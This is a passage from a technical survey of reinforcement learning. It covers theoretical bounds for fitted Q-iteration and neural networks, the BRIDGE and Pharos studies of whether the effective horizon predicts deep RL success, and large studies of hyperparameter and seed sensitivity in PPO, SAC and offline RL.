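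Small neural networks can have a very large dimension. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w·x − b), where w holds its weights, x its inputs and b a threshold. Suppose each complete combination of the lock is represented by a list of 400 random signs, again scaled to length 1. With a probability of about 99%, no two different lists have a dot product of 0.5 or more. A unit with b = 0.5 and the right combination's list as its weights then outputs 0.5 for that combination and exactly 0 for all the others. This single unit, with 401 parameters, can represent any of ten billion silent locks. Seeing 0 for a million combinations doesn't determine the output for the next one, so the dimension is at least ten billion. Every 37 additional inputs allow roughly ten times as many combinations.

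A bound for any problem a small ReLU network can represent has to cover locks too. Networks can still be useful, because the measure depends on the worst function the unit could represent, and the values in a real task may look nothing like a lock.

A small dimension doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm either. The general algorithm Olive keeps all candidates that the data have not ruled out, follows the most optimistic one, and eliminates those whose predictions fail. It needs few samples when the Bellman rank is low, but Jin and colleagues point out that it is not computationally efficient in general. For some problems there is probably no efficient algorithm. Kane, Liu and colleagues studied MDPs with deterministic transitions and a fixed number of actions, where both the optimal Q-values and the optimal state values are linear in known features. A modest number of samples is enough to solve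 these MDPs, but the group proved in 2022 that no algorithm can always solve them in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. Their proof turns a hard logic puzzle into an MDP, so an algorithm that learned to solve the MDP quickly would also solve the puzzle quickly.

### Fitted Q-iteration as repeated regression

The best-known guarantees for neural networks assume both completeness and coverage and leave exploration aside. Fan and colleagues analyse fitted Q-iteration, a simplified DQN:

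1. Draw n fresh, independent steps (s, a, r, s′) from a fixed distribution.
2. Label each one with y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the current network.
3. Train a new network to predict the labels, and make it the current network.
4. Repeat K times.

The third step is ordinary regression, because the labels don't change while the new network trains. In DQN, the target network keeps the labels fixed until its next refresh, and samples from the replay buffer replace the independent draws.

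Ignoring logarithms, the average loss of the final policy is at most

C κ |A| n^(−β/(2β + D)) / (1 − γ)² + 4γ^(K+1) R / (1 − γ)²

where C is a constant, κ measures coverage, |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. The second term is what remains of the initial error after K rounds. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, it falls below 0.1 after 78 rounds.

The first term is the regression error, which depends on D, the number of inputs, and β, the smoothness of the backed-up values. Roughly, β = 1 means nearby states have similar values, and β = 2 means the slopes also change gradually. For DQN's 28,224 pixels and β = 1, halving the error would take about 10^8,497 times as much data. Fan and colleagues avoid this by assuming the backed-up values are built in layers from simpler functions that each use few inputs. D is then the number of inputs to the hardest of these functions.

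A problem's difficulty can show up as a large coverage term, κ. If the data contain all ten billion combinations of the lock equally often, κ is about 100,000 for a policy that opens it. Even if the error fell like 1/√n, offsetting this factor would take ten billion times as much data, so the theorem does not avoid the lower bound for the lock.

### When the samples depend on each other

Steps in a replay buffer are not independent, because each state follows from the one before. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, extend the analysis to such data under five assumptions:

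- The state consists of numbers between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many actions.
- The samples come from a process whose statistics stay constant over time, and the dependence between two samples fades exponentially with the distance between them.
- The noise in the labels is independent of the state and action.
- Backups of the networks in the class are smooth functions with the layered structure described above.
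- The data cover the policies that arise during learning.

Up to logarithms, the regression error then shrinks like n^(−β/(2β + 2D)). The dependence doubles D, which makes the guarantee much weaker:

| Inputs D | Smoothness β | Data to halve the error, independent samples | Data to halve the error, dependent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 times as much | 64 times as much |
| 4 | 1 | 64 times | 1,024 times |
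| 10 | 1 | 4,096 times | 4.2 million times |
| 10 | 2 | 128 times | 4,096 times |

For a table, the factor is about 4. In the theorem, D can be smaller than the number of inputs if the states that occur lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as they might for a robot whose joints constrain each other.

The doubling may come from the proof rather than from the dependence between samples. Halgryn and colleagues estimate that n dependent samples are worth about n/log n independent ones, which alone would increase the number of samples needed by only a logarithmic factor. The larger penalty comes from a term for the size of the network class, which is squared in their bound but not in the bound for independent data. They don't prove a matching lower bound.

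They also measured the dependence in three simple environments, CartPole, FrozenLake and LunarLander. It faded over time in all three, but only slowly in CartPole. In the training batches it was weaker and faded roughly exponentially, as the theorem assumes. These batches came from a sampler that takes blocks of consecutive steps, since the proof requires batches in time order without duplicates. DQN's usual random draws violate this requirement, but this hardly matters, because sorting a batch leaves its average error unchanged, and only about one in 2,000 batches of 32 drawn from a buffer of a million contains a duplicate.

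The condition on the noise is more of a problem, because the noise can depend on the state. In a maze with one slippery square, for example, the labels are random for moves from that square and exact for moves from any other.

### Where could the smoothness come from?

The regression bounds assume that backups are smooth. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (Qi, 2026) derives this smoothness from the dynamics of systems that move continuously under random noise, like a particle in a fluid. The maximum over actions puts kinks into the value function where the best action changes. Noise then averages the values over neighbouring states and rounds the kinks off. After one backup, the Q-values have well-behaved second derivatives with respect to the state, although they may still have kinks with respect to the action. This smoothing weakens as the time step shrinks, so very short steps require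 larger networks.

This requires noise that acts on every component of the state. In a robot with noisy motors, the noise acts directly only on the speeds, because the positions change only through the speeds. Atari games often have no noise. Qi also assumes that the system's equations are known and explicitly claims no convergence theorem for Q-learning from samples.

*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyzes deep V-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each state and chooses actions by predicting where each one leads. The paper splits the error of every update into six parts: fitting the network, reusing old transitions, constructing targets, replay, choosing actions with an outdated or inexact score, and exploration. The loss of the final policy is at most a weighted sum of these parts over the last H − 1 rounds, so errors from earlier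 rounds don't affect the bound.

The theorem guarantees that the loss shrinks to zero if a simulator can restart from random states for every sample, the scores for choosing actions are exact, and exploration fades out. For the version with a replay buffer and gradient descent, it guarantees only that the loss vanishes if all six parts do. In one constructed example with γ = 0.9, a score error of 0.1 makes the policy almost 0.18 worse forever, although everything else is perfect.

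Unlike the other neural analyses here, this one includes an example in which Kolomeytsev verifies completeness and coverage instead of assuming them. The example is a low-rank MDP, which has the structure of a linear MDP except that the learner does not know the features. Its transition probabilities are sums of a few products, each with one factor for the current state and action and one for the next state. The network has to learn smooth functions of the state, so the error still shrinks like n^(−β/(2β + D)), more slowly than the 1/√n rate for known features.

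### What DQN does differently

Deep agents break several of these theorems' assumptions. Their policy changes as they learn, so their data change too. Fan and colleagues draw data from a fixed distribution, and Halgryn and colleagues assume that one fixed policy generated the whole buffer, leaving changing policies to future work. The coverage assumption also requires the data to already contain the rewarding parts of the environment, but finding those parts is most of the task in Montezuma's Revenge.

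Fan and colleagues also assume that optimisation succeeds, with each round finding the best network in the class. DQN takes one gradient step at a time, each on 32 samples. In the theorems, by contrast, n is the number of samples in a complete fit. *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (2022) includes the optimisation error in its bound, but only for a two-layer network whose training step is reformulated as a convex problem. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* (Xu and Gu, 2019) analyses gradient steps on a deep network with dependent data. It requires a network so wide that its weights barely move during training, which makes the network behave almost like a weighted sum of fixed features. The LayerNorm theorem of Gallici and colleagues also covers gradient steps, but it does not bound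 how far the resulting values are from the optimal ones.

The smoothness assumption is doubtful for many tasks used to test deep agents. In Pong, the value of a state can change abruptly when the paddle is one pixel too low to reach the ball. The layered structure might still allow for this, for instance if an early layer computes the distance between paddle and ball, but nobody can confirm that from the agent's data. The constants C and κ are just as hard to obtain, so even a developer who accepts every assumption cannot calculate how many samples a particular game would need.

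## Does the theory predict when deep reinforcement learning works?

The difficulty measures of tabular theory are easier to test on real games than the bounds for neural networks are. Researchers use a program to write out the complete table of a game and compute from it how hard the game should be. They then train deep agents on the same game and check whether the agents struggle where the theory predicts they will. Two groups have done this on a large scale and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

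### Writing out the table of a video game

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) made the first large attempt in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic MDPs, of which 67 come from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (video games with randomly generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (small gridworlds with doors and keys). For each MDP, a program starts in the first state, tries every action, records the reward and next state, and repeats this for every new state it finds. It then merges states that look the same and have the same consequences.

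The games were shortened to keep each table below 100 million states. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. In most of the Atari games the agent acts only twice per second, so ten steps cover five seconds of play.

They trained PPO and DQN on each task for up to 5 million steps, using five seeds and two values of the hyperparameter that mattered most. An agent solved a task if it reached the highest possible return, which the table gives exactly. PPO solved 95 of the 155 tasks and DQN solved 117.

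### Good moves under random play

The best predictor they found concerns an agent that acts completely at random. In the three-square corridor from the beginning, where only the bottom exit pays, one can work out the Q-values of a policy that tosses a coin at every step. With γ = 0.9, they are:

| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| s2 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| s3 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

These values are mostly lower than the optimal ones, because a random agent wanders and often leaves by the wrong exit. But "down" still has the higher value in every row. So an agent that evaluates only random play, and then always takes the highest-valued action, behaves optimally here.

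Laidlaw and colleagues found that this works in 104 of the 155 MDPs. PPO solved 80 of those 104 (77%), but only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, later proved that picking the action with the highest Q-value under random play always works in one class of problems. Transitions must be deterministic, every sequence of actions must lead to a different state, and the only reward must be for success at the end. An action's Q-value is then proportional to the chance that random moves after it lead to success. If the value is above zero, success is still possible, so an agent that always picks the highest value never enters a dead end.

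The argument fails when rewards differ in size. Suppose the top exit of the corridor gives a reward of 0.6. From s1, going up gives 0.6 immediately, while going down and then moving at random gives 0.54 on average. The agent would leave by the top exit, although going straight down would give 0.81.

### GORP and the effective horizon

An agent can often fix such mistakes by looking a few steps ahead before it relies on random play. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy):

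1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that follow it and then continue at random. Average the returns.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average and permanently adopt its first action.
4. Move on to the next step of the episode and repeat.

In the altered corridor, k = 1 fails. With k = 2, the sequence "down, down" followed by random moves returns 0.626 on average. This is only slightly more than the 0.6 for going up, so GORP needs about 200 episodes per sequence to tell the two apart with 95% reliability. With k = 3, a single try of "down, down, down" returns 0.81, which is enough to show that going down is better. Increasing k gives GORP more sequences to try, but it can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed for each.

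The effective horizon H combines the two costs. With A actions, GORP plays A^k × m episodes for each decision, and H is the exponent that gives the same number as a power of A:

H = k + log_A m

The definition uses the combination of k and m that needs the fewest episodes per decision while still finding an optimal policy at least half the time. For example, with three actions, k = 2 and m = 81, H is 2 + 4 = 6, and each decision takes 3⁶ = 729 episodes. An episode of T steps contains T decisions, so GORP needs T² × A^H steps. Trying every sequence of actions for the whole episode would take on the order of T × A^T steps, so GORP needs far fewer steps when H is much smaller than T.

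The silent lock opens only when all ten digits are right, so it allows no such reduction. Random play favours the correct first digit, but after that digit it opens the lock only once in a billion attempts. GORP therefore needs about a billion episodes per digit, and H is about 10, the full length of the episode. This may explain some of PPO's 24 failures on tasks where random play ranks the actions correctly. Random play also ranks the actions correctly in a 15-step version of Montezuma's Revenge, but with 18 actions and an upper bound of 8.2 on H, the formula gives an upper bound of more than 4 trillion steps.

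If every correct action earns a reward, however, H is small and hardly grows with the length of the episode. It stays small even if the rewards all arrive at the end, because GORP's random episodes run to the end and collect them. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, the road-crossing game, the computed bound on H is 8.1. With that value, the formula gives about 18 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ for trying every sequence of actions. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

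### How good were the predictions?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four older measures. The rank correlations below cover only the tasks that the agent solved, and show how well each bound orders those tasks by the number of steps the agent needed. The fourth column shows the factor by which a bound typically missed PPO's number of steps. The last column shows how often a cutoff on the bound correctly predicted whether PPO would solve a task.

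| Basis of the bound | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Correct predictions, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All action sequences (worst case) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to visit everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Number of table entries | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 67% |
| Lookahead that ignores all later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 75% |
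| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 86% |

Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time, so the worst-case bound is nearly useless here. The number of table entries gives about the right order of magnitude but is a poor guide to which tasks are harder. This is a problem for tabular theory because its standard bounds depend mainly on the size of the table. The effective horizon ranks the tasks by difficulty about as well as one deep agent's results predict the other's ranking (0.77).

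These figures deserve somewhat less weight because the cutoffs were the ones that best fitted the results and the tasks overlap a good deal. For example, BRIDGE includes eight versions each of Breakout and Freeway that differ only in length.

The effective horizon predicted the effect of changing the rewards less well. Laidlaw and colleagues built 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with extra rewards for progress, such as opening a door. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the lookahead measure that ignores later rewards had a higher correlation, 0.70. The effective horizon's predictions for DQN were typically wrong by a factor of 12, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of 1.9.

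The theory's most informative failure is a 30-step version of Pong, where GORP needed more than 80 million steps, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learn to hit the ball once and reuse the skill in later rallies. GORP has to learn each step separately, so the effective horizon does not account for generalisation, which is the main reason for using a network.

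*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) suggests a reason why an algorithm as crude as GORP resembles PPO. In its account, deep methods behave roughly like an agent that chooses actions that usually precede success, without allowing for its own better choices later. The paper's measure of the resulting inconsistency rises with the estimated effective horizon across 140 random MDPs. These MDPs had at most 122 states, so the result is only weak evidence about video games.

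### Adding randomness and a network

GORP returns to exactly the same state again and again, which is impossible if outcomes are random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced its averages with a neural network. Their algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), learns the policy for one step of the episode at a time:

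1. Play m episodes, using the policies already learned for the earlier steps and random actions from there on.
2. Train a network to predict the rewards that followed each state and action under random play.
3. Apply k − 1 rounds of fitted Q-iteration to these predictions, as in the analysis of Fan and colleagues.
4. Fix the policy for the current step as the action with the highest predicted value, then move on.

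With k = 1, there is no third step, so the network learns only from returns that the agent actually received. The method therefore does no bootstrapping and avoids the deadly triad. With a small k, it bootstraps only a few times.

This is also why the proof needs weaker assumptions than most others for neural networks. The class of networks must contain the Q-values of random play and of the first few backups, but it need not be Bellman complete. Without completeness, each extra backup multiplies the bound on the data by about 5, which is tolerable if k is 2 or 3 and hopeless if it is 50. For networks with n weights and ℓ layers, the bound is roughly

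k × 5^k × T³ × n × ℓ × A^H / ε

steps, where ε is the allowed loss and H is now k + log_A(1/Δ²). Here Δ is the smallest difference between the best and second-best values after k − 1 backups. The theorem assumes that training finds the best-fitting network in the class. The numbers are also far from tight. For a ten-step task and a network with DQN's 680,000 weights, T³ × n alone is 680 million, but the experiments ran for only 5 million steps.

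For those experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues made the BRIDGE tasks random by repeating the agent's previous action 25% of the time. PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. Its training times had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL beat both PPO and DQN in three and lost to both in two.

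SQIRL had an advantage in these comparisons, because Laidlaw and colleagues searched for the best k and m separately in every task but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. The evidence is also less direct than in the deterministic study. An algorithm that relies on a short effective horizon succeeds in much the same tasks as PPO and DQN, which makes it plausible that all three succeed for the same reason.

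### Pharos: one game, two kinds of input

*On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It introduces Pharos, a software library that also writes out the complete table of a game but lets researchers choose what the agent sees. One agent might get a picture of the screen and another a list of numbers giving the positions of all the objects, even though the states, actions and rewards are identical.

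The study measured DQN's regret in four kinds of environment. Simple grids and frozen lakes (grids with holes to avoid) have fewer than 100 states, while the library's own versions of Freeway and Breakout have millions. DQN trained for 50,000 steps on the small environments and 600,000 on the large ones, with five seeds and hyperparameters tuned for each kind of environment.

In this study, tabular Q-learning outperformed DQN in small environments but did worse in larger ones. The tabular agent did not solve Breakout in the time allowed.

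The input made a large difference. On a 4 by 4 frozen lake without randomness, DQN's average return was 0.98 with the list of numbers and 0.00 with pictures. In Breakout, pictures worked better. In one version of that game, DQN scored 50 with pictures and 34 with numbers. The study gives no firm explanation, but points out that a complete description of Breakout is a long list of separate facts, and neural networks often learn poorly from that kind of data.

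It then tests how well three measures of difficulty account for DQN's regret. The first is the effective horizon. The second is the diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart when the agent takes the best route. An empty 8 by 8 grid has a diameter of 14, the number of steps from one corner to the opposite one. The third measure uses the suboptimality gaps, which are the losses from taking a wrong action once and acting optimally afterwards. In the original corridor, the gap in s2 is 0.17. A small gap makes a wrong action hard to recognise, so the measure sums 1/gap over all the wrong actions, which gives about 12 for the corridor.

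A linear formula with all three measures, the kind of environment and the type of input explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Fitting separate formulas for each type of input raised this to 30% for pictures and 60% for lists of numbers. The study also fitted one formula for each kind of environment:

| Environment | Variation explained | Factors that were statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
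| Frozen lake | 96% | All three measures |
| Breakout | 92% | Type of input, suboptimality gaps |
| Freeway | 67% | Type of input |
| Simple grid | 42% | Diameter |

The effective horizon was significant in only one of the four. Even the 96% for frozen lake may be partly luck, because the formula has five adjustable numbers and the published results list only six frozen lake tasks, which give 12 average results with two types of input.

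### Can both studies be right?

A correlation should be squared before comparing it with an explained share. Squaring 0.81 gives 66%, which is closer than 81% to the explained share of 9%, and close to the 60% that Pharos found with lists of numbers. The comparison is rough because a rank correlation measures any steady upward trend, while the Pharos formula fits only a linear one in the logarithms of the measures.

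Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the inputs. Each task in BRIDGE has only one type of input, but each task in Pharos appears with two, which share the same table and therefore the same effective horizon. No measure computed from that table can predict both the 0.98 and the 0.00 on the frozen lake, a limit that BRIDGE could not have revealed.

The studies also define success differently. An agent that quickly learns to play almost perfectly but always misses one last brick fails a BRIDGE task, although its regret in Pharos would be low. An agent that plays badly for 4 million steps and then finds the best policy solves the BRIDGE task, but in Pharos its training would have ended long before then.

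Pharos has a much narrower range of tasks, many of which differ only in details such as the number of cars or the width of the paddle. If the effective horizon hardly varies among them, it cannot explain much of the variation in regret. The study also focuses on DQN, though a repeat with PPO gave similar results (a correlation of 0.81 between the two agents' performance). Finally, the study reports only how well the three measures did together. The measures may overlap, so a weak result for the effective horizon in the joint formula doesn't show that it would do badly alone.

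Neither group has trained agents on the BRIDGE games with several types of input and checked whether the effective horizon still ranks the games correctly within each type. I would guess that it does so fairly well for compact inputs and less well for pictures, but there are too few Pharos results to tell.

Even a perfect measure of this kind would be of little use for forecasting, because it would be quicker to train a deep agent on a particular game and see whether it learns. Building and analysing a BRIDGE table took up to five days on as many as 128 processor threads with 500 gigabytes of memory, while training PPO or DQN on the same task generally took two to eight hours.

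## How much do hyperparameters and random seeds change the results?

A published score depends partly on how well someone tuned the algorithm and partly on chance differences between runs. For example, uneven tuning favoured SQIRL in its comparison with PPO and DQN. Separating an algorithm's quality from the effects of tuning and chance takes far more runs than most papers report, and in the largest studies researchers now train hundreds of thousands or even millions of agents.

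### From 3 settings to 41

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts the hyperparameters of well-known algorithms, excluding those that describe the network's shape.

| Algorithm | Year | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1989 | 3 |
| DQN | 2013 | 16 |
| PPO | 2017 | 24 |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 25 |
| SAC | 2018 | 22 |
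| Agent57 (a later relative of DQN) | 2020 | 34 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 41 |

Q-learning's three hyperparameters are the learning rate, the exploration rate and the discount factor. Newer algorithms usually keep the hyperparameters of older ones and add more. Rainbow, for instance, keeps the 20 hyperparameters of DQN with prioritised replay and adds five.

Trying three values of every hyperparameter takes 27 combinations for Q-learning, 43 million for DQN and 282 billion for PPO. Researchers therefore tune a few settings and copy the rest from earlier work. This is harmless if the copied settings have little effect on the results, but we can't tell which settings matter from the number of combinations.

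### Learning rates and exploration in a table

Even with only three settings, tabular Q-learning can converge much more slowly under some learning-rate schedules than others. Watkins and Dayan's theorem guarantees convergence for many schedules, including 1/t (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on). But Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* that convergence time can grow exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) when the rate is 1/t. It grows only polynomially when the rate is 1/t^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1.

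An agent with one state and one action shows why. Suppose every reward is 0, so the correct value is 0, but the table's only entry starts at 10. The target is γ times the current entry, so an update with learning rate α multiplies the entry by 1 − α(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, even a full update with α = 1 removes only 1% of the remaining error. Under the 1/t schedule, the hundredth update removes 0.01%.

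| Learning rate at update t | Updates to halve the error, γ = 0.9 | Updates to cut it to 1%, γ = 0.9 | Updates to halve it, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 530 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| 1/t^0.6 | 23 | 1,600 | 4,300 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) | 10 | 990 | 100 |

The last row is a rescaled version of 1/t that keeps the learning rate at one half or more for the first 1/(1 − γ) updates. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) gives error bounds for this schedule and for the polynomial ones, in a setting where every entry gets an update in each round. For one hard problem, its theory predicts that the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 then multiplies the number of rounds by 10,000, which is still far less than in the first row.

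The one-state example has no randomness, so larger learning rates are always better there. When outcomes are random, larger rates also leave more noise in the table. According to *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization*, constant rates leave a persistent bias, and polynomially shrinking ones can be prohibitively slow. The paper studies a rate that falls linearly to zero by the end of training, so the length of the run must be chosen in advance.

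A higher exploration rate helps an agent find better rewards but also makes it take more wrong actions. Suppose an agent with two actions has found a small reward, and a larger one lies three moves off its usual path. If it moves at random with probability ε, it makes the three necessary moves in a row with probability (ε/2)³, which is once in 8,000 attempts for ε = 0.1 and about once in 300 for ε = 0.3. But with ε = 0.3, the agent also takes the wrong action 15% of the time for as long as it explores at that rate. For SARSA, which is on-policy, the exploration rate also affects which values the table converges to.

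A tabular method can therefore be very sensitive to its settings, but it has few of them, and researchers can use theory to identify a disastrous learning-rate schedule before running the algorithm. For most deep agents, they have to find such schedules by experiment.

### How much does an algorithm rely on tuning?

Adkins and colleagues call an algorithm sensitive if it needs different settings for different tasks to perform well. To measure this, they train it with many settings on several tasks. They record the average return over the whole of training, then rescale it so that 0 is the 5th percentile of the results in a task and 1 is the 95th. The sensitivity is

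(average of the best scores in each task) − (best average score of any single setting)

Suppose an algorithm has two possible settings and the following scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Setting B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Best setting for each task | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Tuning each task separately gives 0.95, while the best single setting for both tasks, B, gives 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.30.

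An algorithm that scores 0.1 with every setting in every task has a sensitivity of 0 but performs poorly, so Adkins and colleagues plot sensitivity against the score when each task is tuned separately. Sensitivity also depends on the choice of tasks and on the range and spacing of the settings. If we add a third task in which both settings score 1.0, the tuned average rises to 0.97 and the best fixed average to 0.77, so the sensitivity falls to 0.20 although the algorithm is the same. Adkins and colleagues warn that people could make an algorithm look robust by adding easy tasks, though the rescaling of scores partly counteracts this.

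Two equally sensitive algorithms can take very different amounts of work to tune, because one may have a single hyperparameter that needs careful tuning and the other a dozen that interact. A second measure, the effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of hyperparameters that someone must tune for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score, while the rest keep their values from the best fixed setting. In the example, the fully tuned score is 0.95, so the threshold is about 0.90. If A and B differ in both learning rate and exploration rate, but tuning only the learning rate raises the average to 0.91, the dimensionality is 1.

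### Normalisation made PPO better but harder to tune

Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to PPO and six variants that normalise some of the quantities it uses. For example, one variant subtracts the mean from the advantages in each small batch and divides the result by their standard deviation. Many researchers expected normalisation to make tuning easier, because it should allow the same learning rate to work for two tasks even if the rewards in one are a hundred times larger.

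Adkins and colleagues varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy and value networks, the strength of a bonus for random behaviour, and λ, which controls how PPO blends returns over different numbers of steps. Five values of each give 625 settings. They trained every variant with every setting on five simulated robot tasks, 200 times per task, for more than 4.3 million runs in total. They left out settings under which a variant diverged in more than 10% of runs.

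None of the six variants both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of normalising advantages raised performance but also raised sensitivity. Performance rose more than sensitivity with the batch method described above, but less than sensitivity with the other two, which divide the advantages by the range between high and low returns. Compressing the value network's targets lowered performance and may have slightly increased sensitivity. Normalising the observations may have reduced sensitivity a little, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

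People may therefore get part of the reported benefit of such techniques only if they tune each task separately. The pattern changed little when Adkins and colleagues left out any one of the five tasks. But all five tasks involve robots in the same simulator, and compressing the targets might help more on tasks with a wider range of reward sizes.

The most useful hyperparameter to tune also depended on the variant. It was λ for plain PPO, the learning rate of the value network for two of the advantage methods, and the learning rate of the policy for compressed targets. Tuning all four hyperparameters instead of three improved some variants but made little difference to others. Researchers who tune only the settings that matter most for plain PPO may therefore choose the wrong ones for a variant.

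### Comparing SAC with PPO

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues used the same measure in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (November 2026) to compare soft actor-critic (SAC), six SAC variants and PPO. They drew settings at random from chosen ranges and trained about 27,000 agents on 14 tasks, seven with continuous actions and seven with discrete ones.

They divide the sensitivity by the tuned score, because an algorithm with low scores can lose fewer points. For example, an algorithm with a tuned score of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.30 loses about a third of its performance under a fixed setting. Another with a tuned score of 0.40 and a sensitivity of 0.20 has a lower absolute sensitivity but loses half of its performance.

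On the continuous tasks, this relative sensitivity was 0.379 for PPO and 0.175 for SAC. It was lowest, at 0.138, for a variant that trains SAC's critic on multi-step returns from replayed stretches of experience. That variant also had the highest tuned score, so an algorithm can perform better without being more sensitive. On the discrete tasks, SAC and its three strongest variants all lost roughly 20 to 30%, and none of the variants clearly improved on SAC.

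The measure assumes that people can find the best compromise for all tasks, including the one they are about to face. Kleuker and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, where the agent uses the setting that did best on all the other tasks. In the example with settings A and B, task 1 would get B and task 2 would get A, for scores of 0.4 and 0.2, far below the fixed setting's average of 0.65. In the experiment, the best variant kept about 75% of its tuned score on continuous tasks, while PPO lost more than half.

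PPO may do better than these figures suggest, because the researchers centred their search on a configuration tuned for SAC. Their results also aren't directly comparable with those of Adkins and colleagues, who used different tasks, hyperparameter ranges and scores.

### 160,000 policies from fixed data

The largest recent study of tuning is *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that never interact with their environment during training. The researchers trained 162,864 policies on 114 fixed datasets, using almost a million hours of GPU time. Their ten algorithms include offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from recorded actions and rewards, and imitation learning methods, which copy the recorded behaviour. They tried about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset.

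Tuning changed which algorithms looked best. With the settings from the original papers, or the closest available ones, the offline method BCQ scored higher than another, IQL, across 49 datasets. After tuning, IQL scored higher. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, often came near the bottom of earlier comparisons, but with tuning it ranked in the middle on continuous tasks. A version of behaviour cloning that copies only the better recordings came first on Atari.

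Omi and colleagues also compared the effects of settings and seeds. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outliers. They measured variation between settings across the whole search range, including poor settings, and variation between seeds from repeated runs of one good setting. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. So hyperparameters matter more than seeds before tuning, but seeds matter just as much when comparing settings that already work.

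All of these agents also learn from the same recordings, whatever their seed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gathers its own data and may have quite different experiences with each seed, so the share could well be lower than 92%.

Most of the improvement in scores on continuous tasks came from the first 25 to 50 hyperparameter settings tried, but the ranking of the algorithms kept changing after that. A team that can test only a few dozen settings can therefore find a good policy but can't reliably tell which algorithm is best.

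Usually only one to three hyperparameters had much effect on a given dataset. For a method with 12 tuned hyperparameters, the top three typically accounted for 74.5% of the total association with the score, compared with 25% if all had mattered equally. On Atari, the learning rate was the most important hyperparameter for every algorithm. On continuous tasks, it was the discount factor for BCQ and the number of hidden units for another method, though the most important hyperparameter often changed between datasets.

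However, much of the benefit of good settings carried over between environments. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of settings from some environments and used the median of each hyperparameter as a new default. On 25 environments not used to choose these values, six algorithms scored 0.70 with the new defaults, compared with 0.47 with a software library's defaults and 0.93 with full tuning. A score of 1 matches the policy that produced the data. The new defaults therefore gave half of the benefit of full tuning, and the other half depended on the particular environment.

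### Do good settings stay good?

An algorithm can do worse than a rival because it keeps its old settings in new conditions, as happened on the Atari 100K test. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) recount that Kaiser and colleagues introduced the test together with their own algorithm, SimPLe, which scored higher than Rainbow. Another group then retuned Rainbow for the smaller amount of data. Among other changes, the retuned agent updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, and bootstrapped after ten steps instead of three. These changes to its settings were enough for Rainbow to beat SimPLe.

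Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested how common such reversals are. They varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents, the retuned Rainbow and a descendant of DQN, on the test's 26 games. Each run lasted either the usual 400,000 frames or 40 million. With five seeds per setting, there were about 108,000 runs.

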